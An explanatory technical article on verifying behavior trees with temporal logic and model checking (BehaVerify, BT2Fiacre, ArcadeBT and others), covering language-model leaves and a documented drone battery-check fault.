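# What robotics verification of behavior trees can and cannot guarantee for language-model agents

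## Behavior trees, temporal logic and language-model leaves

A behavior tree is a program that decides, at short regular intervals, which action a robot or other autonomous agent takes next. Its leaves test conditions or perform actions, and its inner nodes determine which leaf runs. Video-game programmers invented behavior trees because finite state machines scaled poorly as game characters grew more complex, and roboticists later adopted them. They now control industrial arms, inspection drones and a mining robot that places explosive charges in the rock face. Mistakes in such work are expensive, so researchers check the trees against requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Before deployment, they use model checking, which exhaustively searches a mathematical model of the system for a run that violates a requirement. During operation,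 they use runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a run and report violations.

Researchers developed these methods for leaves whose behavior an engineer could write down in full. That isn't possible in some newer agents, where a language model decides what a leaf does.

### Nodes and ticks

A tree runs in ticks. Each tick is one pass through the tree, starting from the root, and the surrounding program triggers ticks at a fixed frequency. A node runs only when its parent ticks it, and it returns success, failure, or running, which means it has not finished. Each leaf is either a condition or an action. A condition tests something, changes nothing, and returns success or failure at once. An action does something and may return running for many ticks before it succeeds or fails.

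*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the classical rules for the inner nodes. A sequence ticks its children from left to right and returns success only if they all succeed. If a child returns failure or running, the sequence stops there and returns the same status. Sequences suit steps that depend on earlier steps. A selector, which many authors call a fallback, ticks its children from left to right until one returns success or running, then returns that status. It fails only if all its children fail. Selectors suit alternative ways of reaching the same goal.

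A parallel node ticks all N of its children. It succeeds if at least M of them succeed, where the designer chooses M, and it fails once more than N − M have failed, because M successes are then impossible. Despite the node's name, some software, such as the common Python library PyTrees, runs the children one after another. A decorator has a single child and changes that child's status or limits when it may run. One decorator swaps success and failure, another stops ticking its child after a set number of failures, and a third returns failure if the child is still running after a set time.

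Every tick starts at the root, so the tree rechecks its conditions each time. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that finds a ball, picks it up and carries it to a bin. If somebody takes the ball out of the gripper and puts it on the floor, the condition "ball close" fails at the next tick, the tick no longer reaches the action "approach bin", and the robot turns back for the ball. The designer never wrote a transition from carrying to fetching. In a state machine with n actions that must all be able to interrupt one another, the designer has to maintain n(n − 1) such transitions.

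A behavior tree needs the running status to react to events during a task. Some early trees lacked it, so an agent always finished its current task before starting another. Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* that such an agent could not react to a fire alarm.

Constant retesting can also do harm. For example, a robot may have to visit two waypoints in order, with the first action returning success only while the robot is near the first waypoint. When the robot leaves for the second, the first action stops returning success, and the sequence sends the robot back. Designers therefore use nodes with memory. A sequence with memory records which children have succeeded and skips them until the whole sequence has finished. Memory is convenient but not necessary, since an ordinary tree with extra conditions can do the same. However,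 the skipped children are not retested, even if they include conditions that matter for safety.

"Sequence" means different things in different behavior-tree libraries, so a diagram alone may not show what a tree does. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the verification tool of the same name, reports that a PyTrees sequence corresponds to what the C++ library BehaviorTree.CPP calls a reactive sequence, and that BehaviorTree.CPP's sequence with memory has no counterpart in PyTrees.

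Statuses carry very little information, so nodes share everything else through a common memory, the blackboard. One leaf might write the ball's position there for another to read. The environment is everything that the tree reads or affects but does not control, such as the wind, people, or other programs on the same computer. BehaVerify assumes that nodes return instantly, so a leaf waiting for a long calculation returns "running" straight away. It also assumes that the environment changes only between ticks.

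### The file-cleaning tree

A small software agent is enough to show most of the problems. It has to deal with one old file, and its tree has three leaves:

```
Selector
├── Sequence
│   ├── BackupExists    (guard)
│   └── ChooseAction    (keep, archive or delete)
└── MakeBackup
```

BackupExists is a guard, a condition that must succeed before a later leaf may run. ChooseAction picks one of three options for the file, carries it out and returns success. MakeBackup copies the file to another disk. The sequence has no memory.

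At the first tick there is no backup. The selector ticks the sequence, which ticks BackupExists. BackupExists returns failure, so the sequence returns failure without ticking ChooseAction. The selector then ticks its second child, MakeBackup, which copies the file and returns success, so the selector returns success. The original file has not been changed yet.

At the second tick the backup exists, so BackupExists returns success and the sequence moves on to ChooseAction. Suppose ChooseAction archives the file and returns success. The sequence then succeeds, so the selector does too, and the tick ends without reaching MakeBackup. If ChooseAction had picked "keep" instead, the file would still be in its place, and the third tick would have run ChooseAction on it again.

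If ChooseAction fails, perhaps because another program has locked the file, the sequence fails too, and the selector ticks MakeBackup even though a backup exists. This does little harm here, but it shows that a selector ticks its next child after any failure, whatever the cause.

*Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) explains ticks with a tree of this shape. Its guard tests whether a number is even. If it is, the leaf behind the guard halves the number; otherwise, the selector's second child triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, the first tick gives 3 and the second gives 10.

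### Requirements in temporal logic

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) deals partly with programs such as operating systems, which run continuously and do not normally halt. Their correctness cannot depend on a final answer. Pnueli reduced most of the requirements for such programs to two properties: invariance, which means that something holds throughout every run, and eventuality, which means that one situation always leads to another at some point. A behavior tree that receives ticks indefinitely is one of these programs.

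Linear temporal logic describes a single run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run ends, we treat it as repeating its last state forever. Branching-time logic adds statements about all or some of the runs that could continue from a given state. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gave an efficient procedure for checking formulas in this logic. In the table, p and q stand for any statements that are true or false in a state.

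| Formula | Reading | It holds in a state if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds now and in every later state of the run |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or in some later state of the run |
| X p | next p | p holds in the following state |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |
| AG p | on all runs, always p | p holds in every state reachable from here |
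| AF p | on all runs, eventually p | every run from here reaches a state with p |
| EF p | on some run, eventually p | at least one run from here reaches a state with p |

The meaning of "next" in temporal logic depends on what counts as a step. In BehaVerify, it means the next tick rather than the next node to run within a tick.

Three statements suffice for the file-cleaning tree. Let *delete* mean that ChooseAction deletes the file in this tick, *backup* that a backup exists at the start of this tick, and *done* that the file has gone to the archive or the bin, in this tick or an earlier one. The first requirement is "delete only if a backup exists":

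G (delete → backup)

The second is "the file is eventually archived or deleted":

F done

Both formulas are weaker than they may seem. The first covers only the tick in which the deletion happens, so a program that destroys the backup a minute later does not violate it. The second sets no deadline, so a tree that archives the file after a billion ticks satisfies F done. Pnueli deliberately left aside whether a system responds within ten microseconds or ten seconds.

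The first formula is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction exact. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Once the agent has deleted a file without a backup, nothing it does afterwards can make G (delete → backup) true of that run, and an observer can identify the tick at which the violation occurred. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. Even if ChooseAction has picked "keep" a thousand times, it may still pick "archive" next. Only an infinite run of "keep" violates F done, and no one ever observes an infinite run. Adding a deadline, as in "done within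 ten ticks", makes the requirement a safety property, because any violation is certain by the tenth tick.

Some requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula (not delete) U backup prohibits deletion before a backup exists, which is safety, and requires that a backup eventually exist, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. They also noted that the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof typically uses a measure of remaining work that cannot keep shrinking forever.

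A model checker tests a linear formula on every run from the starting state of a whole-system model, so G p is equivalent to AG p there, and F p to AF p. EF adds the ability to say that something can happen. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues illustrate it with a drone that moves one cell north, south, east or west at each tick on a 20 by 20 grid. The direction is nondeterministic, meaning that the model checker considers every option and assigns no probabilities. The claim that the drone always eventually reaches its goal is false, and a drone that shuttles north and south forever is a counterexample, a run that violates the requirement. The claim that the drone always *can* still reach its goal, AG EF goal, is true. The corresponding formula for the file, AG EF done, rules out dead ends but does not guarantee progress, so it guarantees much less than AF done. Whether either formula can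 be proved for the file-cleaning tree depends on what one assumes about ChooseAction.

### When a language model implements ChooseAction

In the simplest version, ChooseAction is a rule that archives files older than a year, deletes temporary files and keeps the rest. The leaf could instead send a description of the file to a language model and carry out the option the model names. ChooseAction would then be a language-model leaf, which is a leaf whose action or status a language model's output determines. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) presents Dendron, an early library for such leaves. In Dendron, an action leaf can read a prompt from the blackboard and write the model's text back to it. A condition leaf can ask the model a question with a fixed list of answers, and the designer decides which answers count as success. In one of Kelley's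 examples, such a condition tests whether the user of a chat agent is saying goodbye.

The tree around the leaf stays the same. The first change is that the leaf may no longer give the same output for the same input. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and programs often draw the output at random from them, so the same file can lead to "keep" at one tick and "delete" at the next. Kelley's second example is an agent that inspects photographs of bus stops for damage. Repeated calls on the same image gave differently worded reports with the same verdict. An agent that acts on the verdict can tolerate this variation, but one that searches the report for a particular phrase may not.

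The model also takes a different input. The rule reads an age and a file type, whose relevant values an engineer can list, while the model reads text, which may include the file's name and contents. Reading text is most of the model's appeal, since Kelley's farewell condition can recognize "peace out" and "¡Hasta luego!" without anyone having listed them. But whoever wrote the file has then written part of the leaf's input, and nobody can enumerate the possible inputs like the cells of a grid.

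Language-model leaves also take time to return. One pass through Kelley's inspection tree took up to a minute on a single graphics card. Small models with short answers are much faster. In *SharedKV-BT*, Wake and Wagle (2026) measured averages from under 0.1 to about 0.7 seconds per decision with a model of three billion parameters. Any delay can leave an earlier check out of date. Suppose that ChooseAction holds up the tick for twenty seconds while it waits for the model. BackupExists succeeded before the wait, but another program may remove the backup before the file is deleted. It is safer for the leaf to send its request, return running, and act in a later tick when the answer has arrived. An ordinary sequence tests BackupExists again in that tick, but a sequence with memory skips it, so the deletion still relies on the old check.

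The wording of the options can affect a model's choice for reasons unrelated to the file. Kelley warns of a known effect in multiple-choice questions: if "computer" is on the list of answers and "PC" is not, the model may give much of its probability to the missing synonym, and a worse answer on the list can win. Wake and Wagle found that the order of the options also matters. They tested a system with typed outputs, which are restricted to a fixed list of values for named fields, on choosing how a simulated robot arm should grasp groceries and which one it should take. They gave the model the same 120 recorded situations with the options in seven different orders. The choice changed with the order in 46 of the 120, and the number of correct choices ranged from 90 to 113. Many of the situations repeat one another, so these counts do not estimate a general rate. The system always took the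 option with the highest score, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Turning off random sampling therefore makes a leaf repeatable, but its choice can still depend on how the list is written.

Finally, many agents call a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can replace that model without any change to the agent's code. Wake and Wagle did not study hosted models, but they swapped one small model for another in the same tree. Correct choices on the 120 situations rose from 113 to 120, and the average decision time rose from 128 to 189 milliseconds. Even when a swap improves accuracy, a success rate measured with the old model is no longer evidence about the leaf.

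### When a language model writes the tree

Language models are also used in robotics to generate behavior trees, a separate use that is easy to confuse with this one. Experts used to design the trees by hand, and *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) describes a shift in research towards having language models generate them. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) presents a model with only a billion parameters that takes a task description and a list of the robot's basic actions and returns an executable tree.

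*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes a system that checks behavior trees before they run. A coding agent queries the robot's software for the permitted skills and node types, writes a tree, and submits it. The software rejects any tree with an unknown skill, a bad parameter or a forbidden node. Passing this check means that a tree can run, but not that it will achieve its task. With the commercial model Sonnet 4.6 and a set of ready-made tree fragments, all 60 trees for one set of simulated tasks passed at the first attempt, and 58 achieved their task. With a smaller open model and no fragments, 51 of 60 first attempts passed, but only 30 tasks succeeded.

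Wording affected the results here too. The smaller model, again without the fragments, succeeded on all ten plain paraphrases of an instruction and on two of ten that phrased a constraint unusually, such as "only if needed then fridge". But any error caused by awkward wording is in the finished tree before the robot moves. Sonnet 4.6 took 50 to 70 seconds to produce a tree for a physical robot, and none of that time falls within a tick. The leaves are the robot's own skills, such as navigating or picking up an object, and the model plays no further part once the tree runs. An engineer can read the tree or use a model checker to check it against the same temporal-logic requirements as any other tree, and the result doesn't depend on whether a language model wrote it. If the generated tree itself contains a language-model leaf, its fixed structure can still be checked, but the leaf brings back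 all the difficulties of ChooseAction.

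## How model checking verifies a behavior tree

Model checking examines a description of a robot's program and surroundings, not the robot itself. The description consists of the tree, the effect of each leaf, the ways the environment can change, and the requirement, and an engineer has to write most of it. A translator combines the tree, the leaves and the environment into a finite transition system, which is a finite set of states and the steps between them. The model checker then searches this system for a run that violates the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds in every run of the model. Otherwise, the model checker prints a counterexample, and the engineer has to work out whether the error is in the tree, the requirement, or the description of the leaves and environment.

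With BehaVerify, the engineer writes all four parts in one text file. The tool translates the file for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. It can also generate a Python program from the same file to run the tree on a robot. Serbinowska and colleagues have run such programs on underwater vehicles and quadcopters.

### A drone on a grid

The drone that wanders over a 20 by 20 grid is BehaVerify's standard example. Its tree has the same shape as the file-cleaning tree:

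```
Selector
├── Sequence
│   ├── NeedNew    (is the drone at its goal?)
│   └── NewGoal    (ask for a new goal)
└── NextAct        (north, south, east or west)
```

NeedNew succeeds if the drone is in the same cell as its goal. NewGoal requests a new goal by setting a blackboard variable, *new*, to true. It also clears the variable *act*, which holds the direction of flight, and returns running. NextAct sets *new* to false, nondeterministically sets *act* to one of the four directions, and returns success.

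The environment, not any of these leaves, moves the drone when it updates after each tick. If *act* is north, the drone's y-coordinate increases by one, unless the drone is already at the northern edge, where it stays put. If *new* is true, the environment makes another nondeterministic choice and places the goal in any of the 400 cells.

A state of this system assigns a value to each of six variables: two coordinates for the drone, two for the goal, *act* (a direction or none) and *new*. There are 20⁴ × 5 × 2, or 1.6 million, combinations of values. Each step consists of a tick and the environment change that follows. The drone and the goal both start at (0, 0), so at the first tick NeedNew succeeds and NewGoal requests a new goal. In the run that Serbinowska and colleagues trace, the environment places the new goal at (2, 3). At the second tick NeedNew fails, so the selector goes on to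 NextAct, which picks north, and the drone moves to (0, 1).

### Searching the states

A model checker can grow a set of states to find that the drone can always still reach its goal but may never do so.

To find where EF goal holds ("some run from here reaches the goal"), the model checker starts with every state in which the drone is at its goal. It then adds every state from which at least one step leads into the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The first round adds the states one move from the goal, the second adds those two moves away, and so on. No two cells of the grid are more than 38 moves apart, so after 38 rounds the set contains every state, which makes AG EF goal true.

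The search for states that satisfy AF goal ("every run from here reaches the goal") starts from the same set, but it adds a state only if *all* of that state's steps lead into the set. A drone next to its goal can fly onto it, but it can also fly away, so the first round adds nothing and the search stops. AF goal therefore holds only in states where the drone is already at its goal. The drone starts there, so AF goal holds in the initial state, and the requirement that fails is AG AF goal.

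A counterexample to such a requirement is an infinite run, which the model checker prints as a finite sequence of states ending in a loop. Here the goal is at (2, 3), and the drone flies north to (0, 1), south to (0, 0) and north to (0, 1) again. All six variables now have the values they had after the first flight north, so the drone can repeat the last two moves forever.

Whether this counterexample matters depends on what the nondeterministic choice stands for. If NextAct is a placeholder for an unwritten route planner, the counterexample shows that the planner will have to ensure progress, because the tree alone doesn't. If the real drone picks each direction at random with a fixed probability above zero, it will reach its goal with probability one, so the endless shuttle has probability zero. The model checker still rejects the requirement because one possible run violates it.

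Adding millions of states one at a time would be slow, so nuXmv stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent yes-or-no functions, and computes each round on these graphs. This method works only if every variable has a finite range.

### Describing the leaves

The rules for sequences, selectors and other inner nodes are standard, so a tool can translate them without help, but a leaf can contain any code. In the first version of BehaVerify, which Serbinowska and colleagues presented in 2022, users already had to describe their own leaves, while the tool handled the inner nodes automatically.

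Such a description can contain strong assumptions. In *Formal Verification based Synthesis for Behavior Trees*, Hong, Chen and colleagues model a robot that has to go to a position and pick up a cube. For each action, they list what must be true beforehand and what is true after it succeeds. Pickup requires that the robot is at the position and has not yet picked up the cube. The model checker PAT confirmed that the robot eventually picks up the cube. But in this model, Pickup can fail only if the robot is in the wrong place or already has the cube. Otherwise it succeeds after returning "running" at most twice, so the proof doesn't cover a gripper that slips every time.

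Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, assumes much less. When his tool BT2Fiacre prepares a tree for model checking, a condition may return success or failure at any tick, and an action may return any of the three statuses. A proof then holds whatever the leaves return. However, the model leaves out what an action does to the world, except for what the engineer represents with added variables. For a survey drone, Ingrand proved that a critical battery level leads to an attempt to land, but the proof shows only that the tree ticks the landing action. For the requirement that the drone never fly higher than six meters, he proved that the flight-level variable never exceeds 3. The tree doubles this variable to get the height of its survey waypoints, so the proof doesn't cover the drone's actual altitude.

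*Verification of Behavior Trees using Linear Constrained Horn Clauses*, by Henn, Völker and colleagues, presents ArcadeBT, a tool that translates the program code of the leaves, so no separate description is needed. It can't translate calls to external libraries, so it assumes those calls can return any value.

If the description of a leaf omits something that the real leaf can do, a proof may not apply to the robot. If it permits things that the leaf never does, the model checker may report violations that can't happen, but a proof about all runs remains valid because it covers every real run. An EF claim, which says that something remains possible, may still fail on the robot because it may depend on behavior that only the model allows. For example, the drone model satisfies AG EF goal because it allows flight in all four directions. If a fault leaves the real drone able to fly only north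 and south, the model still permits everything the drone does, but the drone can't reach most goals.

### One transition per tick

The obvious translation makes each visit to a node a separate transition. The tick passes down to a child and back up to its parent, so the drone's first two ticks take 15 transitions. Each state must also record which node is active and what every leaf has returned.

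BehaVerify normally uses a different encoding, which its developers call fastforwarding and which turns a whole tick into one transition. This is possible because a tick contains no loops: each node runs at most once, in an order fixed by the tree. One can therefore write the outcome of a tick as a formula in the values at its start. A variable may change several times within a tick, so the formula uses a numbered version of the variable, called a stage, for each point at which a change is possible. For *act* in the drone's tree, the stages are:

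```
act0 = the value at the start of the tick
act1 = none, if the drone is at its goal; otherwise act0
act2 = act1, if the drone is at its goal;
       otherwise north, south, east or west
```

Stage 1 is the value after NewGoal's turn, and stage 2 is the value after NextAct's turn. If the tick skips a node, the variable keeps its value from the previous stage. The values at the start of the tick determine *act1*, so the model doesn't have to store it, and nuXmv can substitute its definition wherever *act1* appears. Only the free choice of direction requires a variable. Compilers have long used the same technique, called static single assignment.

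Fastforwarding skips the steps inside a tick without hiding violations, because Serbinowska and colleagues define a tree's behavior at the level of ticks. In their definition, a state consists of the values between two ticks, and a step is a whole tick. Fastforwarding constructs exactly these steps, and every choice within a tick becomes a branch of the corresponding step. The resulting system is bisimilar to the defined one, which means that each can match any step of the other and arrive at a matching state. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas in both linear-time and branching-time logic. A requirement can still refer to a value in the middle of a tick if it names the stage.

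Both encodings use BehaVerify's assumption that the environment changes only between ticks, so the slower encoding is no better at detecting a backup that disappears during a tick.

The gain in speed is large. Earlier measurements compared BehaVerify with a different tool, so differences other than the encoding could have affected the results. Serbinowska and colleagues therefore ran both encodings inside BehaVerify, on binary trees of increasing size, with a five-minute limit per check. The times below are averages of three runs on a laptop processor.

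| Nodes | Branching-time check, step per tick | Branching-time check, step per node visit | Linear-time check, step per tick | Linear-time check, step per node visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | timeout |
| 519 | 0.24 s | timeout | 13.62 s | timeout |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | timeout | 153.65 s | timeout |

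A model can take one step per tick or one step per node visit, and the two encodings gave the same verdict whenever the slower one finished. For a tree of 263 nodes, the model had about 770 reachable states with one step per tick and about 74,000 with one step per node visit. Counterexamples are also easier to read with one step per tick, because a violation after five ticks is listed as five steps regardless of the tree's size.

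### Why variables cost more than nodes

With fastforwarding, a state contains no record of the nodes, so the number of states depends on the variables and their ranges. The largest tree in the table has 2,055 nodes but only 8,200 possible states, because its variables are a counter with 1,025 values and a set of yes-or-no values with eight combinations. The drone's tree has five nodes and at least 1.6 million states. A grid of 40 by 40 cells would multiply that number by 16 without adding a node. Serbinowska and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the same tree, a controller for an underwater robot called the BlueROV, took longer to check as the ranges of its variables grew.

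The number of nodes also affects verification time, however. The linear-time check of the largest binary tree took over two and a half minutes despite its few states, presumably because a tick through 2,055 nodes produces long formulas.

Engineers can often shorten a check more by simplifying the model than by buying a faster computer. Ingrand gives the battery three levels (good, low and critical) instead of a hundred percentage points. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated his survey drone in two versions. The first stayed as close as possible to the original, which uses nodes with memory. Proving that the drone's height stays within its limits took 87 seconds. The second version replaced those nodes with ordinary ones and kept the necessary information on the blackboard, which cut the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000 and the proof time to half a second.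 Fast checks encourage people to test more requirements, and one extra requirement exposed a fault in how the original tree handles its battery.

Finite ranges matter because a behavior tree whose blackboard can hold integers of any size can do any computation possible on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. One proof uses a counter machine, a simple program with two integers and instructions that add one, subtract one or test for zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can simulate every Turing machine. A behavior tree can simulate a counter machine by storing the two integers and the number of the current instruction on its blackboard. Each instruction has its own sequence, in which a guard checks whether that instruction is the current one, and an action carries it out and updates the number. A selector above these sequences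 ensures that each tick executes exactly one instruction.

The requirement "the program eventually halts" then becomes F halted for the tree. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no model checker can decide F halted for every tree of this kind. Even a tiny tree can be hard to verify. For the tree that halves or triples a number at each tick, "every starting number eventually leads to 1" is the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for decades without success.

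BehaVerify accepts unbounded integers, but nuXmv must then use a different search method, which handles linear-time formulas but not branching-time ones. All the results Serbinowska and colleagues reported in 2026 are for finite ranges.

### Proofs that survive a change to the tree

A search of the whole state space has to start again when somebody edits a leaf, which is a nuisance because behavior trees owe much of their popularity to how easily one can exchange their parts. Biggar and Zamani (2020), in *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic*, designed a method that avoids this. It describes the whole tree by formulas. The engineer gives each leaf a formula that is true of every run from the moment at which the tree selects that leaf, and the formula for the tree follows from the tree's shape. If ChooseAction never fails, the formula for the file-cleaning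 tree is

(backup and C) or (not backup and M)

where C is the formula for ChooseAction and M the formula for MakeBackup. The tree meets a requirement if the requirement follows logically from this formula being true at every tick.

Proving "delete only if a backup exists" requires M to include the statement that MakeBackup doesn't delete the file. A reader would assume this from the leaf's name, but the proof can use only what is in the formulas. Henn and colleagues regard this as the method's main weakness, since users have to write the formulas themselves and adjust their level of detail to each requirement.

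In return, the method lets engineers verify changes locally. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, extended it to other kinds of controller and proved a rule for exchanging leaves. If a new leaf returns the same statuses in the same states as the old one, and its formula implies the old leaf's formula, then every requirement that held before the exchange still holds. For example, a new ChooseAction that always archives the file has the formula "archive", which implies the old formula, "keep, archive or delete". The engineer only has to compare the two leaves. The same rule applies to entire subtrees, so a team could keep a library of verified parts.

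Biggar and colleagues tried this on a solar-powered drone that must never run out of power in the air and never fly low in dangerous weather. They verified a first design, then refined it part by part, checking only the modified parts. Their theory covers sequences and selectors but not parallel nodes or decorators. It also requires the controller to choose its action from the current input alone, which excludes nodes with memory.

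### Rules instead of states

The Horn clauses in the title of Henn and colleagues' paper are rules of the form "if this, then that". ArcadeBT writes one or more of them for each way in which a tick can move through the tree. In the file-cleaning tree, one rule would be:

```
tick_ChooseAction(X)  ←  success_BackupExists(X)
```

X stands for the values of all the variables. Under this rule, if BackupExists can succeed with certain values, then ChooseAction can receive a tick with the same values. Further rules come from the code of the leaves, and the safety property is also a rule. A solver then tries to find a description of the possible values at each point of the tree, such as "x is positive", that satisfies all the rules. Such a description is an invariant, which Alpern and Schneider's account of safety proofs requires. The description may include values that can't occur, as long as none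 of them violates the safety property.

The method needs only the program and the property as input, and it doesn't list states one by one. But it proves only safety properties, so it can't show that the file is eventually archived or deleted. It also assumes that each child of a parallel node runs to completion without interruption by the others. Henn and colleagues consider this simplification sufficient for many properties.

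### Parallel nodes and real time

In BehaVerify, as in PyTrees, the children of a parallel node run one at a time. Several other tools can model children that run simultaneously. *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, BT2BIP. It translates a tree into BIP, a framework for designing systems out of interacting components. Each node becomes a component, and each connection between two nodes becomes a set of permitted interactions. The paper includes a proof that the translation is correct. If the translation were wrong, the model checker's result might not hold for the original tree.

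Comparing different tools' results on the same tree is another way to find translation errors. One of BT2BIP's examples is a Mars rover that should protect its solar panels in a storm. BT2BIP, BehaVerify and BT2Fiacre all found that the tree can violate this requirement. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, this happens because the rover's response to low power takes precedence over hibernation. The three tools work so differently that they are unlikely to share an error, although agreement on a small example can't prove their translations correct.

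MoVe4BT translates trees into communicating sequential processes, a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange signals. It lets the engineer state how long each node takes and check requirements with time limits. BehaVerify doesn't support node durations, but the engineer can express a deadline in ticks by having the tree count them in a blackboard variable. MoVe4BT doesn't support requirements about the values of variables, and it was about a hundred times slower than BehaVerify on trees of 50 to 20,000 nodes.

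Ingrand's BT2Fiacre models time in the most detail. It translates each node of the tree into a small process in Fiacre, a language made for embedded systems in which a transition can have an earliest and a latest time. The engineer decides whether time passes once per tick, at every leaf or at every node. With one unit of time per node, Ingrand proved that the survey drone's tree reaches its landing action within two units of the battery level becoming critical. This is much stronger than proving that the tree reaches the action eventually, but it assumes that each node takes one unit.

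The survey drone's tree has 38 nodes and 49 million states, which BT2Fiacre's model checker needed 76 minutes and a server with 256 gigabytes of memory to construct. Most of the proofs then took less than five minutes each. Ingrand also checked a tree from Nav2, a widely used robot navigation system. That tree had 172 million states and took 96 minutes. Nav2 adds its own node types, and he used small test trees to prove that his translations of them behave as documented. One of these node types, Recovery, runs a repair action after its main action fails and then tries the main action again. He used the model checker to confirm that with one retry allowed, Recovery fails after the main action's second failure but not necessarily after its first.

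In the comparison by Serbinowska and colleagues, BT2Fiacre failed to prove the drone's height limit within five minutes. That time limit was far shorter than Ingrand's own runs, their laptop had a sixteenth of his server's memory, and the two versions of the tree differed because the tools use different node types. BehaVerify is clearly faster on this problem, but the test doesn't show that BT2Fiacre would never finish.

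BT2Fiacre's advantage is that an engine can execute the Fiacre model directly on the robot, in place of the usual behavior-tree library. The robot then runs the same tree that the model checker examined, and only the code of the leaves comes from outside the model. BehaVerify instead generates a separate program, and its developers test whether that program behaves like the model.

The table sets out the main differences. Most of the entries for the last four tools come from a comparison by BehaVerify's own developers.

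| Method or tool | Requirements | Description of a leaf | Parallel nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggar and Zamani | linear-time | formula written by the engineer | none | none |
| ArcadeBT | safety only | the leaf's own code | one child at a time | none |
| BT2BIP | linear-time | automaton | simultaneous | none |
| MoVe4BT | linear-time, without variables | process | simultaneous | duration of each node |
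| BT2Fiacre | linear-time and branching-time | any status, plus chosen variables | simultaneous | earliest and latest moments |
| BehaVerify | linear-time and branching-time | updates written by the engineer | one child at a time | ticks, with a counter |

### Constructing a tree from its requirement

One can also try to compute a tree that is correct from the start, instead of checking a finished one. Colledanchise, Murray and Ögren (2017) do this for agents in hostile environments in *Synthesis of correct-by-construction behavior trees*. Their algorithm takes a finite model of the agent, a set of permitted environments and a task in linear temporal logic, and produces a tree that is guaranteed to carry out the task. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input.

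*BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses a behavior tree as the requirement itself. In its example, a robot must reach one place within a time limit, recharge if its battery is at 80 percent or less, and then reach a second place. A tree expresses the recharging condition more clearly than a single long formula would. The tree is translated into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker can then search for a run that fulfills the task, and the robot can use that run as its plan.

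Hong and colleagues combine search with model checking. Their program generates candidate trees, checks each one, and uses the results to decide which to develop further. It found suitable trees for several robot missions in under an hour. Each check uses the engineer's list of what the actions require and achieve, so a tree built this way can still fail if the gripper slips.

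## How verified robot programs have failed

A proof about a behavior tree applies to a robot only if several assumptions hold. The requirement has to cover what matters, the model has to describe how the robot really moves, and the software that ticks the tree has to follow the same rules as the model. Many models also assume that nothing in the environment changes during a tick. There is also no proof unless the model checker finishes. Researchers have documented problems with each of these, but mostly in models and simulators, and there is little evidence from robots in daily use.

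### A requirement that nobody wrote

Ingrand proved that his survey drone attempts to land when its battery is critical. When Serbinowska and colleagues recreated the tree in BehaVerify, they checked a slightly different requirement and found a run in which the battery is critical and the drone doesn't land. The fault lies in this part of the tree, shown here with simplified names:

```
Reactive sequence
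├── Sequence with memory
│   ├── Selector
│   │   ├── MeasureBattery   (always returns failure)
│   │   ├── NotCritical
│   │   └── Land             (returns failure once finished)
│   ├── NotCritical
│   └── Selector
│       ├── BatteryGood
│       └── FlyToCharger
├── ... check of the drone's position
└── ... survey flight
```

MeasureBattery always returns failure so that its selector goes on to test the reading. The reactive sequence at the top starts from its first child at every tick, so the battery checks seem to take priority over everything else. But that first child has memory. Suppose the battery is low at one tick and critical at the next:

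| Tick | Battery | Leaves that run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | MeasureBattery, NotCritical (twice), BatteryGood, FlyToCharger | the drone sets off for the charger |
| 2 | critical | FlyToCharger | the drone flies on |

At the first tick, FlyToCharger returns running, and the sequence records that it has reached its third child. At the second tick, the sequence resumes at that child and skips the measurement and both tests. Land can't run until FlyToCharger has succeeded or failed.

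A sudden drop from good to critical doesn't cause this problem. While the battery is good, the sequence succeeds at every tick and clears its memory, so the next tick begins with a new measurement. The drone is in danger only if the battery passes through "low" first, which is how batteries normally run down. Ingrand also ran the tree with random battery faults, and the drone landed as expected, so those runs evidently didn't expose this order of events.

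His proof wasn't wrong. The formula he checked was, in simplified form,

G ((measured and critical) → F land)

where *measured* means that MeasureBattery has just finished. At the second tick in the table MeasureBattery doesn't run, so the left side is false and the formula holds. Ingrand's stronger result, that the tree reaches the landing action within two units of time, has the same starting point. It counts from a completed measurement, not from the moment the battery becomes critical. Serbinowska and colleagues left the measurement out of their requirement: whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical, the landing action must be active too.

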